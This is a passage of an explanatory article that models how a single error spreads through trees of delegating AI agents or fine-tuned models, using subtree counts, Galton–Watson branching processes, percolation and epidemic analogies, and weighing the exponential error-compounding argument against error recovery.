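# How one bad node spreads through a tree of agents or models: what branching factor and depth imply

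## Trees of agents and models, and how much one bad node can reach

A multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents share a task. Each agent is a large language model working in a loop, calling tools such as a web search and reading the results until it has something to return. In many of these systems, one agent splits the task, passes the pieces to other agents and combines what they return. Those agents may split their own pieces again, so the delegation forms a tree. Because each agent works from text that another agent wrote, one agent's mistake can appear in the work of agents that made no mistakes of their own. How far it spreads depends partly on the agents and partly on the shape of the tree. In the simplest case, the shape is determined by the branching factor (how many pieces each agent makes) and the depth (how many times the splitting repeats).

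The terms used to describe trees come from computer science. A node is anything that receives input, produces output and passes it on, such as an agent, a model or a single call to a model. A node that gives work to other nodes is their parent, and they are its children. The root is the node at the top, and a leaf is a node with no children. A node's level is the number of steps between it and the root, so the root is at level 0. The branching factor, b, is the number of children of each node that is not a leaf. The depth, d, is the number of steps from the root to a leaf.

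Suppose someone asks an agent to compare the rules on drinking water around the world. The agent starts three more agents, one for each of three continents. Each continent agent picks three countries and starts an agent for each, each country agent starts one for each of three pollutants, and each pollutant agent starts three that read one document each. Here b = 3 and d = 4. The levels hold 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 nodes, 121 in total, and the 81 document readers are the leaves.

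### Errors that go down and errors that go up

A node is contaminated when its output is wrong, either because it made an error or because it relied on a wrong input. The first contaminated node in a spread is the seed. In a tree of delegated work, text crosses each link twice, as an instruction going down and as a result coming back up, and errors can travel in either direction.

In downward spread, an error passes from a parent to its children. If the agent for Europe tells its three country agents to look up limits that expired twenty years ago, they may all do careful work on the wrong question, and so may everything beneath them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version in which the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated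 each other's work on current supply chains. The instruction was so vague that this could happen without any of the three making a mistake.

Errors spread upward when a parent combines its children's results. A document reader can mistake micrograms for milligrams, the pollutant agent then copies the figure into its summary, and the country agent bases a ranking on it. The parent often has little to check the results against. In Claude Code, a coding tool, a subagent works in a separate context (the text available to a model) and returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is meant to keep search results and logs out of the main conversation, but the evidence behind a wrong claim usually stays with the child as well.

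Briefs passed down the tree and reports passed up it are worth treating separately because they fail at different rates and for different reasons. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. The estimate is rough because it relies on logs from essentially one framework. For reports, the paper measures how many findings are lost when an agent condenses what it has read. Omitting a finding is a different fault from making a false claim, and a parent agent might handle the two quite differently.

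One error can spread both down and up the tree. A bad instruction led the subagent to study the wrong chip crisis, and the subagent then returned an irrelevant result to the lead agent. The number of nodes below an error therefore measures how much work it spoils, but not how much it harms the final answer.

### Systems with this shape

The narrowest tree is a pipeline, with b = 1, in which each agent passes its output to exactly one successor. The widest has d = 1, with one coordinator and many workers. Anthropic's research system has this form, and so does OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the root session is at depth 0 and nesting is limited to depth 1 unless the user changes the setting. The agent program OpenClaw lets agents delegate through depth 5 by default, with at most five active children each. Still, a tree of 121 agents is large for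 ordinary use. In logs of 7,244 coding sessions, He found that 7.8% spawned a subagent and that none went beyond depth 1.

Models also form trees. A developer trains a base model, several groups fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data), and other groups fine-tune the results. Each node is a model, and each link passes down a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A flaw in the base model can pass to every model derived from it. Ordinarily nothing passes back up, because fine-tuning a copy doesn't change the original, so only the downward half of the analysis applies.

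### Counting the reach

In the worst case for downward spread, every contaminated node contaminates all of its children. The reach of a seed is then its subtree, meaning the seed and every node below it.

A node at level k has b children, b² grandchildren and so on, down to b^(d−k) leaves. Call the total S:

S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−k)

Multiplying S by b shifts every term up by one power, so subtracting S from bS cancels everything except the last term and the first. That leaves (b − 1)S = b^(d−k+1) − 1, and hence

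S = (b^(d−k+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

For the root of the example, k = 0 and S = (3⁵ − 1)/2 = 121, which is every node in the tree. For a leaf, k = 4 and S = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. In a pipeline the formula gives 0/0, but the sum is d − k + 1 ones, so S = d − k + 1. The table gives the levels in between and adds the count for upward spread, where a seed reaches itself and each of its ancestors.

| Level | Nodes at this level | Reach of one seed, downward | Reach of one seed, upward |
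|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 121 | 1 |
| 1 (continents) | 3 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 (countries) | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 (pollutants) | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (documents) | 81 | 1 | 5 |

The bad instruction from the Europe agent contaminates 40 nodes, about a third of the system. The same kind of mistake by an agent in charge of one pollutant contaminates four.

### The average seed

If the seed is chosen uniformly at random from the 121 nodes, its average downward reach is the mean level of the tree's nodes plus one.

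The total reach of all 121 possible seeds equals the sum, over all nodes, of the number of seeds that could contaminate each one. Those seeds are the node itself and its ancestors, so a node at level k contributes k + 1. The total is therefore the sum of all the nodes' levels plus the number of nodes. Dividing by the number of nodes gives the mean reach per seed, which is the mean level plus one.

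In the example, the levels add up to 3 + 18 + 81 + 324 = 426. Adding 121 gives 547, and 547/121 is about 4.5. The figures in the table give the same total, since 121 + 3 × 40 + 9 × 13 + 27 × 4 + 81 = 547.

The argument doesn't require every node to have the same number of children, so the result also holds for lopsided trees. It is standard in the analysis of algorithms, where the sum of the levels is called the "path length" and helps measure how much computation is needed by procedures that split a problem into parts. Delmas, Dhersin and Sciauveau (2016), in *Cost functionals for large (uniform and simply generated) random trees*, count ancestors in the same way to show that the path length equals the sum of all subtree sizes minus the number of nodes. Ralaivaosaona and Wagner (2016), in *Additive functionals of d-ary increasing trees*, use an equivalent form, subtracting one from each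 subtree's size before adding the sizes together.

The proof also explains the last column of the table. The average upward reach is 4.5 too, because the totals in both directions are counts of the same pairs, each made of a node and one of its ancestors (or the node itself). The spread around that average differs. Going up, every seed reaches the root, which writes the final answer, but none reaches more than five nodes. Going down, one seed in 121 reaches the whole system and two in three reach only themselves.

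### Why the worst case is so far from the average

The average reach is 4.5, far below the worst case of 121, because most nodes are leaves. In the example, 81 of the 121 nodes are leaves, about 67%, and in any large regular tree the share is close to (b − 1)/b. The leaves and the pollutant agents together account for 108 nodes with a reach of four or less, which leaves only 13 with a larger reach.

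The balance is quite exact. Moving up one level cuts the number of nodes by a factor of three and raises the reach of each by slightly more than three, so every level contributes a similar amount to the total of 547: 121 from the root, then 120, 117 and 108, and 81 from the leaves. Each level adds roughly one node to the average, with the leaves adding a bit less. For a regular tree that is not tiny and has b of at least 2, the average reach comes to approximately

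d + 1 − 1/(b − 1).

If transmission is certain, the average seed's reach depends mostly on depth, while the worst case, a bad root that reaches the whole tree, depends on both depth and branching factor. Adding one level to the example, so that d = 5, increases the tree to 364 nodes. This roughly triples the worst case but raises the average only from 4.5 to 5.5. Keeping d = 4 and raising the branching factor from 3 to 10 increases the tree to 11,111 nodes but raises the average only to 4.9.

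The same pattern holds for the extreme shapes of a 121-node tree. The average reach is 61 nodes in a pipeline and just under 2 with one coordinator and 120 workers, but a bad root reaches all 121 nodes in both.

Which of the two figures matters depends on where the seed comes from. Choosing the seed at random assumes that the root is no more likely to fail than any document reader, which is doubtful because the root has the vaguest task and the most to combine. If the root alone were twice as likely as any other node to be the seed, the average reach would rise from 4.5 to 5.5, as much as if the tree had another level. An attacker does not pick a node at random, so the relevant figure is 121 if the attacker can get at the root's instructions.

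### What the counts take for granted

These figures rest on three assumptions: transmission is certain, only one node starts out bad, and there are no links outside the tree. Each assumption is false for at least some real systems.

The most obvious simplification in the count above is that every error is passed on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that receives wrong information may reject, revise or adopt it, and the error continues unchanged only if the agent adopts it. The kind of error seems to matter a good deal. *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports 750 runs in which a single error went into the first stage of pipelines three to seven stages deep. Three types of failure (a polluted context, conflicting outputs, an action taken too early) corrupted every later stage. An ambiguous delegation partly repaired itself, and in the deepest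 pipelines it corrupted 3.7 stages on average, compared with five for the other three. Errors in calling a tool did not spread at all, because the agent redid the calculation by hand. The paper acknowledges that the result for the three worst types is partly due to how the test chain was built, so it is weak evidence that transmission is ever certain in practice, though the assumption is at least not absurd for some errors.

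The counts also assume that errors start at only one node. Among 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 26 had a second fault, causally independent of the first, that also reached the final failure. If the subtrees below two starting nodes overlap, adding their reaches counts some nodes twice. A single bad source may also start errors at many nodes at once. To test this, Yu and colleagues compare runs in which the wrong information enters at one node with runs in which every agent that reads the shared input receives it.

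The last assumption is that errors travel only along the links between parents and children. This can fail even in a pipeline. In the chains that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier agents' outputs, so an error can skip a stage that would have caught it. Other systems let agents debate or exchange messages across branches of the tree. A shared model can also link agents' errors. According to Anthropic's documentation, a nested subagent in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as its parent, so a whole branch may share one model. Two document readers in that branch can then misread a table in the same way without communicating, and a subtree count would treat their mistakes as unrelated errors.

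## Spread from parent to children as a branching process

If transmission is certain, a bad instruction from the root of the 121-node example contaminates all 121 nodes. Suppose instead that each child relies on its contaminated parent's output with probability p, the transmission probability, and otherwise spots the fault or happens to work around it. The instruction might then contaminate one continent and leave the other two unaffected, or it might stop at the root. The number of contaminated nodes is now random, and its average can be a poor guide to any one run.

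The standard model for spread from parent to children is the Galton–Watson process, which began as a question about surnames. In 1873 Francis Galton asked readers of the *Educational Times* how many surnames would die out if each man had a random number of sons. He and Henry Watson worked out an answer that was partly wrong, although Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published the correct one in 1845.

A branching process starts with one individual, which has a random number of children. Each child has a random number of children with the same distribution, independently of the other individuals, and so on. Here, the individuals are contaminated nodes. The seed has b children and each becomes contaminated with probability p, so the number of contaminated children follows a Binomial(b, p) distribution, the same distribution as the number of heads in b tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability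 p. Its mean, bp, is the reproduction number m, the expected number of children that one contaminated node contaminates. With b = 3 and p = 0.5, m is 1.5, and the chances of contaminating zero, one, two or three children are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

This assumes that p is the same on every link, that siblings react independently, and that no node errs on its own. Independence between siblings is perhaps the most doubtful assumption, and dropping it changes the results considerably.

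Some recent papers on language models use the same ideas. *FoE* (2026), short for "forest of errors", models the mistakes that stem from an initial mistake in a single model's chain of reasoning as a Galton–Watson process that stops when the reasoning does. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines the reproduction number of a false claim passed between agents as the expected number of further false contributions it generates.

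### The average spread

Let the root be the seed. It contaminates m nodes at level 1 on average. Each of those contaminates m children on average, which makes m² at level 2, and in general m^k at level k. Adding up the levels gives the same kind of sum as in the worst case, with m in place of b:

1 + m + m² + … + m^d = (m^(d+1) − 1)/(m − 1).

When m = 1, the sum is d + 1. For a seed at level j, d − j replaces d.

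In the running example, with b = 3 and d = 4, the expected number of affected nodes, including the root, is 2.3 for p = 0.2, 5 for p = 1/3 and 13.2 for p = 0.5. Excluding the root, the number rises from 1.3 to 12.2 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.5. The increase is steep because the error must cross four links to reach a document reader, which happens with probability p⁴, so multiplying p by 2.5 multiplies that probability by 39.

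The branching factor does not affect the chance that the error reaches a particular document reader, but it affects the total because there are b⁴ readers who might receive it. The expected total depends on b and p only through their product, m, while the share of the tree that goes bad also depends on b. Raising b from 3 to 4 with p = 1/2 takes m to 2, and so does raising p from 1/2 to 2/3 with b = 3. The expected total is 31 bad nodes in both cases, which is 9% of the 341-node tree with b = 4 and 26% of the 121-node tree with b = 3.

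### The chance that a spread dies out

Write q_k for the probability that a spread fails to get k levels below its seed. The seed is contaminated by definition, so q_0 = 0. To fail at getting k levels down, the spread has to fail through every one of the seed's children. It fails through a given child if the child escapes contamination, which has probability 1 − p, or if the child is contaminated but its own spread doesn't get the remaining k − 1 levels, which has probability p·q_(k−1). The b children are independent, so

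q_k = (1 − p + p·q_(k−1))^b.

For b = 3 and p = 0.5, the probability that the spread has died out by each of the first four levels is 0.125, 0.178, 0.204 and 0.218. A bad root therefore has a 78% chance of contaminating at least one document reader. That chance falls to 39% for p = 1/3 and 8.8% for p = 0.2.

Now let the tree continue for ever. The sequence q_k can only rise, because a spread that fails to get four levels down also fails to get five, and it can't rise above 1. It settles at a limit q, the extinction probability, which satisfies

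q = (1 − p + pq)^b.

The correct value of q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The sequence starts at 0, below every solution, and the right-hand side increases with q, so the sequence can never pass the smallest solution. Roch (2023) gives the full proof in *Branching processes*. Galton and Watson stopped at q = 1, which is a solution whatever p is, and wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually disappear.

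For b = 3 and p = 0.5, multiplying out the equation gives q³ + 3q² − 5q + 1 = 0, which factors into (q − 1)(q² + 4q − 1) = 0. The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is √5 − 2, or about 0.24. So about a quarter of spreads die out, even in an infinite tree where each contaminated node contaminates 1.5 others on average. More than half of those die at the first step, when the root contaminates none of its three children.

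### Why the threshold is at m = 1, and why a shallow tree blurs it

Picture the right-hand side of the equation as a curve plotted against q, together with the diagonal line on which the two sides are equal. The curve starts above the diagonal, at (1 − p)^b, bends upwards and ends at the corner where both sides are 1. Its slope at that corner is bp, which is m. If m is greater than 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so it must approach the corner from below. Having started above the diagonal, it has to cross somewhere in between, and the crossing point is an extinction probability below 1. If m is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until the corner, and extinction is certain. (A pipeline with certain transmission is an exception: m = 1, and the error goes on for ever.)

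When m = 1, every spread eventually dies out, even though the expected number of contaminated nodes is 1 at every level. Both are true because fewer spreads survive to each deeper level, while the survivors contaminate more nodes there on average. In the running example with p = 1/3, only 39% of spreads reach level 4, and those that do contaminate 2.6 document readers on average.

A developer who estimates m only from runs in which the error reached a document reader will tend to overestimate it. At p = 1/3, the root contaminated an average of 1.56 children in those runs, although the true value of m is 1. Errors that spread far tended to contaminate more children at the start, so a log that omits the errors that died out will make the system look worse than it is.

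The 121-node tree has no sharp threshold like the one in an infinite tree, where the chance of an endless spread is zero up to p = 1/3 and then rises.

| p | m | Expected nodes, depth 4 | Chance of reaching level 4 | Expected nodes, infinite tree | Chance of an endless spread, infinite tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 8.8% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 39% | infinite | 0 |
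| 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 57% | infinite | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 13.2 | 78% | infinite | 76% |

The threshold m = 1 describes what happens over many generations, and four are too few for the difference between slow decay and slow growth to become large. With b = 3, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 crosses the threshold but only raises the chance of reaching the bottom from 30% to 57%. At depth 20, the same change would raise it from 3% to 45%, but a full tree of that depth has more than five billion nodes, and nobody delegates on that scale. For the trees people actually run, m = 1 is a useful guide, but a developer who lowers m from 1.1 to 0.9, for instance by adding checks, should expect a moderate improvement rather than a sudden drop in risk.

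Other threshold criteria may fit trees less well. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* sets its critical boundary where the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) of the matrix of influences between agents equals 1. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which fits adoption and recovery rates to errors in multi-agent systems, also bases its risk criterion on a spectral radius. Such criteria suit agents that talk to one another in rounds, where an error can return to its source and grow. In a finite tree whose links only run downwards, errors can't return, and the spectral radius of the matrix of links is zero however strong the links are. The criterion therefore classes every such tree as stable, including one in which a bad root contaminates all 121 nodes.

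### The same model as percolation

Physicists and probabilists call this model bond percolation. Each link of a network is open with probability p, independently of the others, and closed otherwise. The nodes connected to the root through open links form its cluster. On a tree, this cluster is exactly the set of nodes that a bad root contaminates. If every node has b children, the critical value of p, above which the cluster can be infinite, is 1/b. This is the same threshold as m = 1.

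Percolation theory also covers irregular trees. If the tree is infinite and each node's number of children is random and independent of the others, the critical value is 1 divided by the mean number of children. For an arbitrary infinite tree, Lyons's *Phase Transitions on Nonamenable Graphs* gives the critical value as 1 divided by the tree's "branching number", a kind of average branching factor along its infinite paths.

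The branching number can be much smaller than the tree's width suggests. Suppose each node k of an infinite pipeline has a side tree with b = 3 that ends after k levels. The number of nodes per level grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.7 each level. But because the side trees all end, an error can persist forever only by travelling down the pipeline, so the branching number is 1 and no p below 1 sustains a spread. Width anywhere in the tree adds to the damage, but it helps an error persist only if the wide parts lead to further delegation.

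### How large a spread gets below the threshold

When m is below 1, the sum 1 + m + m² + … has a finite total even in an infinite tree, and the expected size of a spread is

1/(1 − m).

For p = 0.2 in the running example, the expected size with unlimited depth is 2.5 nodes, barely more than the 2.3 nodes at depth 4. Far below the threshold, extra depth makes little difference because errors usually die out before reaching the deeper levels. Closer to the threshold, the expected size grows quickly, reaching 10 nodes at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99.

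The variation grows faster still. Let W be the size of a spread, which equals one plus the sizes of the spreads that start at the seed's contaminated children. W varies for two reasons. Those smaller spreads differ in size, which contributes m times the variance of W itself, and their number differs, which contributes the variance of the number of contaminated children, σ², times the square of the mean size. Hence

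Var(W) = m·Var(W) + σ²/(1 − m)², which gives Var(W) = σ²/(1 − m)³.

If siblings are contaminated independently, σ² is bp(1 − p). At p = 0.3, the mean size is 10 and the standard deviation is 25. About a third of spreads never leave the seed and half contaminate no more than two nodes, so a few large spreads account for most of the mean. A developer who watched twenty errors in such a system might well see only small spreads.

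There is an exact formula for the whole distribution:

P(W = n) = (1/n) · C(bn, n − 1) · p^(n−1) · (1 − p)^(bn−n+1).

Here C(bn, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 links out of bn. A spread of n nodes has bn links to children, and exactly n − 1 of them must transmit, because every contaminated node except the seed has one contaminated parent. This explains everything in the formula except the factor 1/n, which is needed because some choices of links don't describe a possible spread. Each choice gives a list of how many children each node contaminated, taking the nodes one at a time. Some lists with the right total are impossible because the spread would have run out of nodes before the n-th. Any list with the right total has n rotations, made by repeatedly moving the first entry to the end, and exactly one of them describes a possible spread.

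At the threshold, this formula gives a very long tail. For b = 3 and large n, the probability that a spread contaminates exactly n nodes is close to 0.49/n^1.5. Roughly one spread in ten contaminates at least 100 nodes, and one in a hundred contaminates at least 10,000. The average size is infinite even though every spread is finite. In a real tree, a spread can't be larger than the number of nodes.

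If each node has many children and each child is unlikely to be contaminated, the binomial distribution is close to a Poisson distribution, which depends on m alone. The size of a spread then follows the Borel distribution,

P(W = n) = e^(−mn) · (mn)^(n−1)/n!,

with mean 1/(1 − m) and variance m/(1 − m)³. This is handy when a coordinator has dozens of workers and only m is known. It also shows that the branching factor has some influence beyond its part in m. At m = 0.9 the variance of the size is 900 in the Poisson case and 630 for b = 3. At m = 1.5 the extinction probability is 0.11 for b = 2, 0.24 for b = 3, 0.37 for b = 10 and 0.42 in the Poisson case. When m is the same, spreads through many unreliable links fizzle out more often than spreads through a few reliable ones.

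Above the threshold, the spreads that die out are still small. Roch proves that they behave like spreads with a transmission probability below the threshold. For b = 3 and p = 0.5, the equivalent probability is 0.19, and the spreads that die out contaminate 2.3 nodes on average, including the seed. Spreads in the 121-node tree divide similarly. The 22% that never reach a document reader average 1.8 nodes, and the other 78% average 16.4.

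### When siblings accept or reject an error together

Independence is hard to defend when all the children of a node read the same message. The three continent agents may all accept a plausible mistake in the root's instruction, or all catch a glaring one, especially if they run on the same model. In the extreme case, a contaminated node contaminates all b children with probability p and none otherwise.

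The reproduction number is still bp, so the expected number of contaminated nodes at each level is unchanged, and so is the threshold. The extinction probability is different. A spread dies out if the seed passes nothing on, with probability 1 − p, or if it contaminates every child and all b of the resulting spreads die out:

q = 1 − p + p·q^b.

For b = 3 and p = 0.5, the smallest solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.62, compared with 0.24 for independent siblings. In the 121-node tree, the chance that a bad root contaminates any document reader falls from 78% to 40%. The expected total is still 13.2 contaminated nodes, so the spreads that reach a document reader are larger, averaging 30 nodes instead of 16.

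All-or-nothing spread is like independent spread with one extra random step at the start. The seed must first contaminate its three children, which happens with probability p. Each child then passes the error on with probability p, independently of its siblings, just as each child in the independent model accepts the error with probability p. The chance that an all-or-nothing spread lasts for ever is therefore p times as large: 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. In percolation theory, the all-or-nothing model is known as site percolation, because the random outcome is assigned to each node instead of each link.

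Reality presumably lies somewhere in between. Anthropic's vague semiconductor brief sent only one of three subagents to the wrong crisis, so siblings don't always go wrong together. Write ρ for the error correlation, which measures how strongly siblings tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 for independent siblings and 1 for all-or-nothing transmission. Suppose that half of all bad messages are subtle, and each child accepts them with probability 0.8, while the other half are crude, and each child accepts them with probability 0.2. The average is still p = 0.5, ρ is 0.36, and the extinction probability is

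q = ½(0.2 + 0.8q)³ + ½(0.8 + 0.2q)³,

whose smallest solution is 0.43.

Miller, in *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*, compares independent and all-or-nothing transmission on random networks where people differ in how infectious they are. He proves that, for a fixed average probability of transmission, a large epidemic is most likely if everyone is equally infectious, which is the independent case. It is least likely in the all-or-nothing case, where some people infect all their contacts and the rest infect nobody. Miller (2008), in *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks*, extends these bounds to a much wider class of networks, with stronger results for those that look like trees locally.

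Differences in how easily the children are fooled don't have this effect. In Miller's model, these differences leave the chance of an epidemic unchanged, though they can reduce its size because a person may be exposed several times. In a tree, each node has one parent and faces a given error only once, so if careful and careless children are placed at random, only their average p matters. Variation changes the outcome when siblings share it, as they do the wording of a common instruction.

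Correlation matters more in wide trees. The variance of the number of contaminated children is

σ² = bp(1 − p)(1 + (b − 1)ρ),

so going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 multiplies it by b. Below the threshold it multiplies the variance of the total size by b as well. Above the threshold, take m = 1.5 again but with ten children per node and p = 0.15. An independent spread has a 63% chance of lasting for ever in an infinite tree, and an all-or-nothing spread has a 9% chance.

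Whether correlation between siblings helps or hurts depends on how many contaminated document readers the system can tolerate. If one is enough to ruin the job, it is better for siblings to accept or reject errors together, because more runs then avoid contamination entirely. If the system can absorb a few bad readers but not thirty, correlation does harm, and testing is less likely to reveal the problem because the bad runs are rarer.

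### A few nodes with many children

Real trees are rarely regular. Most agents may delegate little while a few start a large number of helpers. If the number of children, N, varies independently from node to node and each child is contaminated independently with probability p, the extinction probability is the smallest solution of

q = E[(1 − p + pq)^N],

where E denotes the average over the possible values of N. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, use this form for any distribution of contacts, including one in which 10% of people are "superspreaders" with many more contacts than the rest.

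If one node in ten has 21 children and the rest have one each, the average is still 3, as in the running example, so p = 0.5 again gives m = 1.5 and an expected total of 13.2 nodes over four levels. But the extinction probability is 0.86 instead of 0.24, and the chance that the error gets four levels down is 21% instead of 78%. Most seeds start in a chain of single-child nodes, where the error has an even chance of stopping at each link. If it reaches a node with 21 children, it will probably keep spreading.

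Epidemics show how strong this effect can be. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fits a branching process to early outbreaks in different countries and concludes that about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of transmissions. With the paper's central estimate of how unevenly people transmitted and a reproduction number of 2.5, a single imported case would fail to start a lasting epidemic about 86% of the time, compared with 11% if the number of infections per case followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that such variation also allows large outbreaks when the reproduction number is below 1.

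In a tree of delegated work, the threshold for spread depends only on the average number of children per node, as long as nodes with many children are as likely as those with few to adopt a parent's error. Each child has exactly one parent, so an agent with 21 children is no more exposed to its parent's errors than an agent with one child. Epidemics in human contact networks differ because a person with many contacts is more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. Uneven contacts therefore lower the transmission probability at which an epidemic becomes possible.

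The average also doesn't show how much depends on where the error starts. In the uneven tree above, a spread that starts at a node with 21 children has a 79% chance of lasting forever, compared with 7% for one that starts at a node with a single child. The coordinator at the root often has the most children of any node in a system, and in that case the 79% figure is the relevant one for errors that start there.

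## When any node can err: what depth does and what branching does not

The branching process models how an error spreads from a single bad node in a system otherwise free of mistakes. In practice, any of the 121 agents in the example can misread a table or invent a figure. Suppose each node errs with probability ε when its inputs are correct, and a contaminated parent still contaminates each child with probability p.

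### The risk at each level

Let u(k) be the probability that a node at level k is contaminated. The root has no parent, so u(0) = ε. A node at level k + 1 can go wrong in two ways. It makes its own error with probability ε. If it doesn't, it can still rely on a wrong input from its parent, which happens with probability p·u(k). Hence

u(k+1) = ε + (1 − ε)·p·u(k).

Writing a for (1 − ε)p and applying the formula repeatedly gives

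u(k) = ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^k).

The term ε·a^j is the probability that the ancestor j levels up made an error and that every node since then made none of its own but took over the mistake. If a is less than 1, the sum approaches a limit as the tree gets deeper:

ε/(1 − a) = ε/(1 − (1 − ε)p).

With ε = 0.02, the risk at each level is as follows.

| p | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Limit |
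|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 100% |

When p = 0.5, about half of the inherited errors disappear at each link. A deep node then has roughly twice the error risk of a node that inherits nothing, and adding levels makes almost no difference. When p = 0.9, the risk approaches a limit of 8.5ε. Four levels reach less than half of that limit, so each extra level still adds noticeably to the risk. The risk approaches certainty only when p = 1.

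### What branching changes instead

The branching factor doesn't appear in the formula, so, as with a single seed, it has no effect on the risk to any one document reader. For p = 1, that risk is 9.6% whether each agent has three children or thirty. Correlation between siblings doesn't change it either.

This assumes that ε and p stay the same as b grows. An agent that writes thirty briefs may well write worse ones than an agent that writes three, which would put its children at greater risk.

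The branching factor b determines how many leaves there are. With p = 1, the example has an average of 7.8 contaminated document readers out of 81. With b = 10 it would have 961 out of 10,000, which is the same proportion. The chance that at least one of the 121 nodes makes an error of its own is 1 − 0.98^121, or 91%, even though each reader's risk of contamination is at most 9.6%. A developer will therefore see very few perfect runs, and reducing transmission hardly helps. The chance that at least one reader is contaminated falls only from 91% at p = 1 to 90% at p = 0.5, because at least one of the 81 readers usually makes an error of its own.

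Branching also determines how many leaves share one ancestor's mistakes. With p = 1 again, 81 separate pipelines of five agents each give every document reader the same 9.6% risk as the tree, and the same average of 7.8 bad readers. But the standard deviation is 13 readers for the tree and 2.7 for the pipelines, because a mistake by one continent agent in the tree spoils the work of 27 readers. All 81 readers are correct in 8.7% of runs for the tree and 0.03% for the pipelines, because a perfect run requires 121 agents to be correct in the tree and 405 in the pipelines.

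### The chain behind the compounding argument

With b = 1 and p = 1, the tree becomes a chain that passes every error on, and the probability that all n steps are correct is (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 5%, the probability that all ten steps are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. People often use this calculation to argue that AI agents can't be trusted with long tasks. The steps can be agents in a pipeline, successive actions by one agent, or single words.

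Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at New York University and Meta, applied the argument to tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one after another. According to notes on his 2023 keynote, *Objective-Driven AI*, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n if each token is wrong with probability e. He concluded that such models could not be made factual. In a 2024 interview he conceded that independence between errors was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). He still called the models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

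For a 10,000-token answer to be right half the time, the per-token error rate e would have to be about 0.00007. A model that is right this often must either make extremely few errors or recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the assumption of independent, unrecoverable errors fits trained models guided by a verifier.

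Defining an "error" as a token after which no correct answer is possible would keep the formula valid, because errors would then be unrecoverable by definition. But e would no longer be the rate at which a model writes something false. A model that writes a wrong sum and corrects it in the next line has made no error in this sense. So e could be tiny, and nobody could estimate it from how often the model makes mistakes.

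The argument has four premises, which don't all matter equally: every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, nothing downstream repairs a mistake, and the result depends on every step.

### Unequal and correlated errors

If error rates differ between steps, the chain succeeds less often than it would if every step had the average error rate. A chain of ten steps that each fail 5% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time. If nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average error rate is still 5%, but the chain succeeds only 50% of the time.

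Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If half of all tasks have an error rate of 10% per step and the other half have none, the average is again 5%, but 67% of ten-step runs succeed. *Hallucination Cascade* found such differences between topics: its average score for unsupported claims ranged from 0.27 on photosynthesis to 0.49 on black holes. Using a single error rate averaged over topics therefore tends to make long chains look less reliable than they are.

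The success rate is also higher when errors occur together, because further mistakes don't matter in a run that has already failed. If ten steps each fail 5% of the time, the chance of a flawless run ranges from 50%, when no two errors occur in the same run, to 95%, when all ten steps fail together or not at all. If errors are independent, the chance is closer to 50%.

### Recovery and unneeded steps

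Allowing recovery from errors makes a much bigger difference. With ε = 0.05, the recursion gives these probabilities that the last step of a chain is correct.

| Steps | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 66% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 66% | 90% |

If each step has even a one-in-ten chance of recovering from an inherited error, a chain of 100 steps does about as well as one of 30. The exponential decline holds only if recovery is impossible, or so rare that the chain ends before it matters. I expect most disagreements about compounding errors are about the recovery chance p, because both sides can accept the same error rate ε.

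Models sometimes recover from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, compares transcripts of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with 32 failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was markedly better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the failed action.

Often, the result also doesn't depend on every step. An agent may open a document it never uses, or compute a figure that it leaves out of the report. If only five of the ten steps matter, the chance of success rises from 60% to 77%. A developer can also make a step less critical, for instance by running it several times and taking a vote.

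### Does the failure rate stay constant over a long task?

METR's data on task length provide an indirect test. METR gave AI agents software tasks and recorded how long people needed for each one. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people need, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

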